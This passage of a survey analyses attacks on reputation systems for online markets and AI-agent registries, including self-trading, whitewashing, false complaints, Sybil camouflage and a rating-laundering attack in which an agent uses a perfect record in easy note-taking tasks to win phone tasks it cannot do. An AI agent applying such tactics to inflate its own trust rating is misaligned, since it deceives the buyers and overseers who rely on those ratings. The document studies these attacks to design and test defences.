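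The cap is weakest when an attacker can trade with himself, since he then loses only the transaction fees. If he passes $1,000 back and forth between a fake buyer and his seller account until he has recorded 50 sales, he has a record of $50,000. This takes 100 payments, which cost $1.70 at Ramji and colleagues' average fee of $0.017, and he can now steal $5,000. If the market took a 10% commission on every sale, the fake record would cost $5,000 and he would gain nothing, but honest sellers would have to pay the same commission.

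### Proof that a deal took place

Srivatsa and colleagues try to keep fake deals out of the record by accepting a report only if it comes with proof of a transaction. Before a deal, each party uses a private cryptographic key to sign a description of the deal and the time, and the two exchange signatures. Neither can forge the other's signature, so an attacker can't flood a stranger with complaints about deals that never happened.

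The exchange of signatures has to be fair, because a cheat who gets his victim's signature but withholds his own can file a report when the victim can't. Requiring the party with the lower rating to sign first would let a highly rated cheat collect signatures from everyone and give none in return. That rule failed this way in simulations where 20% of the nodes were malicious.

Srivatsa and colleagues therefore use a contract-signing protocol in which a trusted third party steps in only if the exchange fails. If either side doesn't commit, neither gets a valid proof. The third party judges whether both sides agreed to the deal, not whether the seller delivered what he promised.

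Signatures require hardly any capital, although each member needs a certified key. They don't stop two colluding accounts from signing as many fake deals as they like, as Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge. To counter this, they weight each rater by how closely its past ratings of shared partners agree with those of the person asking. In their simulations, this remained effective even with many colluding nodes, whereas weighting raters by the ratings they had received failed with only a few. The method doesn't help a newcomer who shares no partners with anyone.

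Few registries require such proof. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites Xiong and colleagues' finding that more than 98% of the feedback in the ERC-8004 registries includes neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A rule that accepted only feedback from proven deals would therefore discard nearly all of it at first.

### Using up trust with each open deal

Zhang and colleagues propose an exposure cap that fake deals can't raise. Like maximum flow, it represents trust as links with limited capacity. A payment can go ahead only if enough unused capacity leads from the buyer to the seller, and the system reserves that capacity on every link along the way. If the buyer is satisfied or neutral, the system releases the capacity for later payments. If she complains, the system removes it permanently.

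In Dana's case from the previous section, one open deal of $2 would leave $1 of the attacker's $3 limit, and a complaint would make the reduction permanent. The design builds on Bazaar, an earlier system that applied the same idea to conventional online markets. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the sum at risk stayed within the capacity that honest members had extended to the attacker. The attacker can still earn more capacity by serving honest buyers well, so this cap is also weaker when honest trade is profitable in itself.

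Because only the buyer judges a deal, a malicious buyer can use false complaints to destroy honest members' trust in one another. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage with two rules. A buyer gains capacity to send payments through honest members only by paying honest sellers and reporting that the deals went well, and each payment path has a maximum number of links. If that maximum is four, a buyer who has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of capacity between honest members. He keeps whatever he bought, so the attack may cost him less than $100.

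The system also needs a few trusted members at the start, and a new provider has to pay one of them to get its first link. Authorising a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is reasonable for a $100 purchase but is 4 to 21 times the value of a one-cent job.

Reserving capacity can also block honest deals. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (2010) studies a related system, in which each payment uses up credit that payments in the other direction restore. It finds that the share of failed payments approaches zero as the network becomes larger or denser or has more credit. That result assumes any two members pay each other at equal rates, but a shop mostly receives money.

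### Trust earned in one task and used in another

A record can also be genuine but of little use in predicting how the next deal will go. *ReputationPro* (2013) treats a seller who builds a rating on cheap goods and cheats on expensive ones as one case of a broader problem, in which the earlier deals differ from the next one in price, product category or some other respect. The obvious solution is to keep separate ratings for different kinds of deals, but each rating is then based on less evidence.

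Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study this trade-off for language-model agents. Their system keeps a separate rating for each skill and adds evidence from related skills at a reduced weight w:

rating = (direct successes + w × related successes) / (direct attempts + w × related attempts)

Suppose an agent has passed its only phone task and 12 of 24 note-taking tasks. Its phone rating is 1.0 if only the phone task counts, 0.52 if all tasks count equally, and 0.65 if each note-taking task counts a tenth as much as the phone task (w = 0.1).

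In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing evidence from one skill to rate another helped when agents differed a lot, direct evidence was scarce and the skills were related. Xia and Wang measured how far the chosen agents fell short of the best available ones. With one attempt per agent and skill, borrowing reduced the shortfall from 0.176 to 0.107. It made no difference when direct evidence was plentiful, and a single overall rating was enough when the agents were similar. Borrowing between unrelated skills was slightly harmful.

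Xia and Wang then checked whether separate ratings helped in published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. Fourteen agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks in seven apps. Using the best agent overall gave an average score of 0.743, and using the best agent for each app gave 0.784. They repeated the comparison for three levels of difficulty and for a harder set of 380 tasks.

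| Tasks | Attempts per agent and app | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| All 168 | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang say the gain is larger where the skills are less correlated. But they chose the best agents and measured the gain on the same tasks, so lucky results count as skill. An agent that passes half its tasks on average can easily score 10 percentage points too high over 24 attempts. Luck matters more with fewer attempts, and the gains in the table do mostly shrink as attempts increase. Some of the gain may therefore be noise, and testing the chosen agents on new tasks would show how much.

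### Laundering a rating across skills

Borrowed evidence also lets an attacker earn a rating in an easy skill and use it in another. Xia and Wang tested an agent that had a perfect record in note-taking but no record in phone tasks and no ability to do them. Among the honest agents, the two skills correlated at 0.86, so borrowing between them looked justified. With w = 0.1, the system gave the attacker the phone tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94.

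A single note-taking task was enough. After B perfect note-taking tasks and no phone attempts, the phone rating is wB/(wB), which equals 1 however small w and B are. Limiting the amount of borrowed evidence therefore doesn't help. Xia and Wang report that the attack works from w = 0.05 upwards, but by their formula any positive weight should work. Estimating the correlation from the data doesn't help either, because the honest agents' skills really are related.

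Only one of the four defences Xia and Wang tried stopped the attack, reducing the shortfall to zero. It borrows nothing from other skills for an agent that has never attempted the skill being rated. An attacker could get around it by failing one phone task and passing 64 note-taking tasks, which gives it a phone rating of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. Xia and Wang consider this a lot of effort, but it may not be if note-taking tasks are easy. An attacker that passes one phone task by luck doesn't need the 64 note-taking tasks, since its rating is then 1.

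The attack takes so little work partly because the formula has no newcomer rating. If each skill started with one good and one bad act, as in the beta estimate, one perfect note-taking task would raise the phone rating only from 0.50 to 0.52. Reaching 0.8 would take 30 such tasks, and a limit on borrowed evidence would then be useful.

These results apply to work that a program can check. For translation or writing, a market has to rely on customers' opinions, which an attacker can fake for every skill at once.

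A market could also use an agent's record in other skills to decide whether it gets a first small job, but let only its record in the skill itself determine how large later jobs may be. With a separate 10% cap for each skill, an agent with $1,000 of honest note-taking and no phone record would start with a newcomer's $10 allowance for phone tasks. Honest agents would also have to start small when they moved to a new skill.

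## Combined attacks and how defences are tested

A market would normally run several defences at once, since caps, bonds and separate ratings for each skill can work alongside an update rule. These defences can undermine one another. For example, fast punishment limits an on-off attacker but also makes it easy to ruin an honest agent's reputation with false reports.

### One false complaint

An honest agent might have a rating of 0.95 in a market where the threshold is 0.8 and ratings rise at a rate of 0.01 and fall at a rate of 0.1. One false complaint lowers its rating to 0.855, and it needs about 106 good acts to get back to 0.95. If 1% of its acts go wrong by accident, it has a two-in-three chance of failing at least once before it recovers.

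| Moving average | Rating after one false complaint | Good acts to get back to 0.95 | False complaints that push it below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises and falls at 0.01 | 0.94 | 18 | 18 |
| Rises and falls at 0.1 | 0.855 | 11 | 2 |
| Rises at 0.01, falls at 0.1 | 0.855 | 106 | 2 |

A rival can also hold this agent's average rating below 0.8 by continuing to file false complaints. This takes about one false complaint for every four genuine sales with equal speeds, but only one for every 68 with the unequal speeds.

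*Addressing Common Vulnerabilities of Reputation Systems for Electronic Commerce* (Yao, Ruohomaa and Xu, 2012) lists six requirements for a robust system. One is that a rating should drop quickly when a well-behaved agent starts to cheat, while honest users stay protected from misinformation and one-off accidents. A formula that receives only good and bad reports can't do both, because a true report of a first fraud looks the same as a false complaint.

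A market can make complaining risky instead. In Prost's design for scientific publishing, critics stake some of their own reputation, and a critic loses 1.5 times as much for unfounded criticism as for equally unfounded praise. If a paper might turn out better or worse than expected by the same margin, a critic should criticise it only when she is more than 60% sure it will do worse.

That discourages slander, but also honest criticism. In Prost's simulation, reviewers who were indifferent to risk criticised 42% of clearly overrated papers when the two penalties were equal, and 36% when the penalty for unfounded criticism was twice the other. For strongly risk-averse reviewers, the share fell from 19% to 13%. Prost adds that a given loss matters less to someone with a large reputation, so criticism could become a privilege of established researchers.

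### Setting honest raters against each other

Sun and colleagues describe a conflicting-behaviour attack, which discredits honest raters without any false reports. The attacker treats two groups differently, for instance by forwarding one group's messages and dropping the other's. Both groups truthfully report what they have seen, and each concludes that the other is lying.

Suppose two groups of nodes deal with the same ten contacts, and an attacker owns three of those contacts. The groups agree about seven contacts and disagree about the attacker's three, so if the system measures honesty by agreement, each group's honesty rating of the other settles near 0.7. If nodes ignore raters with honesty ratings below 0.8, warnings no longer pass between the groups, and a node that has cheated one group can approach the other without its members knowing.

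The system could check which contacts the disagreements concern. Here they all concern the same three, which suggests that those contacts are behaving inconsistently. But a group of liars who had agreed to slander three honest nodes would produce the same pattern. Keeping separate ratings for each group would avoid the disagreement, but each rating would be based on less evidence.

### Two weaknesses in one market

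A market facing a long-term attacker can manage late fraud reports or easily created identities fairly well when only one is present. Late reports allow a one-off batch of extra frauds, and a new identity gives the attacker one fresh start, but the two together let him cheat almost all the time.

Suppose a seller cheats as soon as his rating reaches 0.8, continues until it falls below that, and then changes his name. He makes ten sales a day, newcomers start at 0.5, and buyers accept newcomers for a few sales on special terms. If reports arrive 14 days late, he can cheat 140 buyers under each name. (His honest sales also take 14 days to count, so he prepares the next account while he uses the current one.)

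| Rule | Share of frauds under one name, long run | New names, reports at once | New names, reports 14 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, no forgetting | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 94% |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.01 | 19.5% | 1% | 60% |

Under the moving average, changing names is a bad plan when reports are immediate, since the seller must earn each new rating before using it. Both moving averages would therefore pass a test of whitewashing alone. The slow one resists the combined attack best because the seller must make 92 honest sales under each name. Starting newcomers at zero would raise that to 161, but 47% of his sales would still be frauds. Delaying his payment until buyers have had time to complain would work much better.

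Sybil attacks also combine well with camouflage, in which raters tell the truth first to gain influence. Jiang, Zhang and Ong (2013) studied this combination, as well as Sybil attacks combined with whitewashing. Suppose a market weights raters by the beta estimate of their honesty and ignores anyone below 0.7. An attacker with 30 new accounts has no influence, because each starts at 0.5, and a single account with a long honest record can't outvote 20 honest raters. But if each of the 30 accounts first files eight true reports, they all reach 0.9 and can outvote 20 honest raters with the same rating. This takes 240 true reports, which the attacker can produce by copying other raters.

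### Five systems against sellers who plan

Kerr and Cohen simulated a market in which reports of cheating arrived late, and cheats could open accounts for free and run several at once. They tested five trust systems and predicted weaknesses in each from its design.

| System | How a buyer judges a seller | Expected weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | Own experience only | Cheats reach buyers who have no experience yet; new names; exit |
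| Beta Reputation System | Own experience and other buyers' reports | Late reports; new names; small honest sales before a large fraud; exit |
| TRAVOS | Own experience if there is enough, otherwise reports weighted by past accuracy | Similar to the beta system |
| Yu and Singh | Own experience if there is enough, otherwise neighbours and their contacts | Late reports; new names; small honest sales before a large fraud; exit |
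| Basic Trunits | The market reserves some of the seller's trust units for every sale | Exit; surplus trust; new names, if newcomers get free units |

The systems have different weaknesses. A buyer who relies only on her own experience is safe from false reports, but in a large market she seldom meets the same seller twice, so nearly every seller is a stranger. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's earlier proposal, prevents a seller from using the same units of trust for two sales at once, which limits what he can steal before the first report. But a newcomer needs units to make a first sale, and if the market gives them away, a cheat can collect them again under each new name.

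In their experiments, Kerr and Cohen also found two tactics they hadn't seen described before, which they call proliferation and countermeasures. In both, a cheat floods the market with offers to win sales unfairly or to interfere with the rating system. Honest sellers in the simulation could produce up to ten products each, so 250 of them could make at most 2,500 offers. A cheat who never ships anything can advertise all 1,000 products, so 250 cheats could make 250,000 offers. If buyers chose at random among sellers with equal ratings, nearly every sale would go to a cheat. None of the update rules in this market limits how many offers an agent makes.

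In a companion paper on a testbed for such experiments, Kerr and Cohen (2009) say that they had "readily defeated" several noteworthy systems and that this revealed limits in the original evaluations. Those evaluations had mostly simulated sellers who behaved consistently or cheated at random. The test platform can also hide weaknesses. ART, an existing competition platform, used one fixed price for every transaction, so a system could look safe there even if it was vulnerable to sellers who build a rating on cheap sales and then cheat on an expensive one.

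### Tests against a fixed script

Wang argues in *Quantifying and Improving Robustness of Trust Systems* that designers typically check a defence only against specific attacks, which doesn't guarantee robustness against others. *Reusable Defense Components for Online Reputation Systems* adds that many researchers start from scratch, describe their defence only in theory, and use different names for similar attacks. These practices make it hard to tell whether two defences have passed the same test.

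Testing against a scripted attacker can make a weak rule look strong. Suppose a moving average has ρ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.8, and the simulated attacker starts with a rating of 1 and cheats on every other act. Its 26th fraud takes it below the threshold, and the designer reports that the system catches on-off attackers after 51 acts. An attacker that checks its rating before each act, and cheats only when doing so won't take it below the threshold, commits about 210 frauds in its first 1,000 acts and is never caught.

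Tuning the rule to the scripted attack makes this worse. If ratings fall ten times as fast as they rise, a con-man who cheats after every 20 good acts is eventually excluded, but one who cheats after every 60 never is. The rule would pass a test that contained only the first con-man, even if the test included a hundred copies of him.

Human attackers are harder to stop with one tuned setting. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2009) launched a public contest, the Rating Challenge, because researchers had no data on unfair ratings from real people. The average attack is a poor test of a defence, because in a real market others would copy the most successful attackers. In Sun and Liu's television contest, the beta filter failed to stop the most successful attackers.

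The designer of a simulation also knows for certain who is honest. In Kerr and Cohen's market, every buyer eventually learns whether the seller cheated. Real buyers may never find out, or may blame a seller for a courier's mistake, so error rates measured in a simulation are probably too low.

### Ten signals at once

MagMell is Prost's attempt to design for combined attacks from the start. It borrows an idea from HIV treatment, where a virus that resists one drug is still held back by the others. For authors, MagMell uses ten signals. One measures recognition, meaning citations and other use of an author's work by trusted members. The other nine check for signs of manipulation, such as endorsers whom nobody trusts, exchanged favours, or many papers that no one cites. An author's score is the lowest of the ten, so a high value on one signal can't make up for a low value on another.

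Suppose a network of fake accounts changes four signals from 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The average rises from 0.675 to 0.725, while the minimum falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

Prost proves a limit on what manipulation can gain under this rule. Suppose there is some weighted average of the signals that no manipulation can raise by more than it costs. The minimum of several numbers is never above their weighted average, so

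minimum after − cost ≤ weighted average after − cost ≤ weighted average before ≤ highest signal before

Without the attack, the attacker's score would have been his lowest signal, so his net gain is at most the difference between his highest and lowest signals before the attack. The right weights must exist, but the designer doesn't have to know them. If they don't exist, some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the attacker loses by using it, and taking the minimum gives no protection.

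The proof assumes that a trick's effect grows in proportion to its scale. The limit is also loose for uneven profiles, since an author with signals of 0.9 and 0.4 could gain up to 0.5. Prost doesn't claim that suitable weights exist for MagMell, and has tested the design only on synthetic data.

The tests covered three attacks, one at a time: fake accounts that cite the attacker, a ring of real members who cite each other, and a flood of machine-written papers. The table shows how many percentage points a newcomer with one strong paper moved in the ranking. These figures don't account for the resources each attack requires.

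| Attack | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 50 generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 | −33.1 | +18.2 |
| 20 fake citations | −60.0 | +14.6 | −25.9 | +15.9 |
| 400 fake citations | −61.8 | +42.0 | −16.0 | +39.0 |
| 20 citations from a ring | −48.3 | −15.3 | −38.4 | +23.6 |
| 400 citations from a ring | −61.8 | −10.7 | −42.9 | +39.4 |

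Under the minimum, every attack except the small flood backfires badly. But the minimum also helps slanderers, because anyone can cite a rival. By Prost's figures, 20 fake citations lower the score of an established researcher of average quality by about 50 points. When an account loses ten points or more, MagMell sends it to a human examiner, who can clear it, but examiners have limited time and the attacker can send more fake citations. Prost notes that the table doesn't measure harm to competitors.

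In a separate simulation, 5% of the authors formed a coalition that always endorsed its own members and returned every citation. Without checks, its members ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality. Checks that flagged the most suspicious 2% of accounts reduced that lead only to 34 points, because most of the coalition fell outside the 2%. A fixed limit, which penalised authors who returned more than half of the citations they received, put the coalition 27 points below honest authors. These colluders followed a script, however. A coalition that returned just under half of its citations would stay within the limit and probably keep part of its advantage.

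### Attackers that learn

An attacker can work out a simple rule without inside information. If a displayed rating falls from 0.95 to 0.855 after one bad act, each bad act removes 10% of the rating. If the next good act raises it to 0.8565, each good act closes 1% of the gap to 1. The attacker can find the threshold by running down the rating of a throwaway account until buyers stop dealing with it.

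For more complicated systems, a program can search for an attack by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a reward for those that work, and gradually chooses them more often. *Robustness evaluation of trust and reputation systems using a deep reinforcement learning approach* applies this method to rating systems. The designer doesn't have to think of the attack first. However, a failed search is little evidence that the system is secure, since a better program or a longer run might still find an attack.

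Attackers that adapt are still missing from much of the recent work, including the 2026 experiments by Butt and by Sarker and colleagues.

Prost argues that taking the minimum of the signals should hinder an attacker that learns from rewards. Averaging gives the attacker a small reward for raising any one signal, so it can improve step by step. With the minimum, it gets no reward unless it raises the lowest signal, or all of the lowest signals at once if several are tied.

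But recognition determined the score for 93% of honest accounts in the baseline simulation. A learner in that position gets a reward for raising recognition alone, until another signal becomes the lowest. This might look like the small flood in the table, where five generated papers gain a newcomer about three points, so a learner would probably discover small floods and spread them over many accounts.

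Prost has planned a test of this but hasn't run it. The simulation would have 10,000 accounts, 5% of them controlled by attackers. In each of 100 generations, a genetic algorithm would keep the most successful of 200 strategies, recombine them and change them slightly. Each strategy could mix fake accounts, rings, generated papers, coordinated reviews and honest work, and switch between them over time. Its score would be the rank it gained minus its costs, under several assumptions about how much attackers care about those costs.

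To guard against lucky results, the plan is that Prost would retest the winning strategies in 30 fresh runs and report only the results of those runs. Even if 200 strategies all gain nothing, the best one will seem to gain about 5.5 rank points when chance moves each measurement by about two.

### What a convincing test would report

A rule that trusted nobody would reduce every attacker's gain to zero. Tests of a defence therefore have to report the damage to honest agents alongside the attacker's gain, and Prost's simulations measure that damage. The first version of MagMell ranked an inactive newcomer at the 89th percentile and a strong, established researcher at the 75th. No simulated attacker would have revealed this fault.

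Prost has also set the criteria for success before running the full test. The table compares some of these criteria with results from the simpler simulations.

| Condition | Result so far |
|---|---|
| The best evolved attack gains less than 5 rank points | Not yet tested |
| Honest authors' ranks match their quality at least 90% as well as under an average | 82% (correlations of 0.51 and 0.62) |
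| Fewer than 1% of honest accounts wrongly punished | 0.5%, if examiners clear nine in ten |
| Honest but unusual accounts examined at most twice as often as others | 2.7 times as often |
| Fewer than half of honest criticisms left unsettled | 98% unsettled |

The last failure is the most serious. MagMell settles a criticism according to how independent readers later receive the paper, which stops a group of friends from confirming one another's claims. But hardly anyone reads poor papers. By the time of settlement, a criticised paper had 1.4 independent readings on average, compared with 79 for an endorsed one, so critics nearly always got their stake back with no gain or loss. When Prost made members spend 15% of their reading on criticised papers, 81% of criticisms still went unsettled, and the ranking of honest authors became less accurate.

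Whitewashing also remains attractive, since 23% of honest accounts in the baseline simulation would have ranked higher under a new name. The design therefore depends on vouching and probation to keep people from switching, but the simulations didn't test whether those measures are strong enough.

A seller market would need the same kind of test, with an attacker who knows the rule, checks his rating before each act and can combine late reports, new names and false complaints. The test should also vary the failure rate of honest agents over a realistic range, because the result can depend completely on that rate. A designer who tested a fast-falling rating only on honest agents that fail 1% of the time would report that the rule harms almost nobody, even though honest agents with a 5% failure rate would be shut out of the market most of the time.
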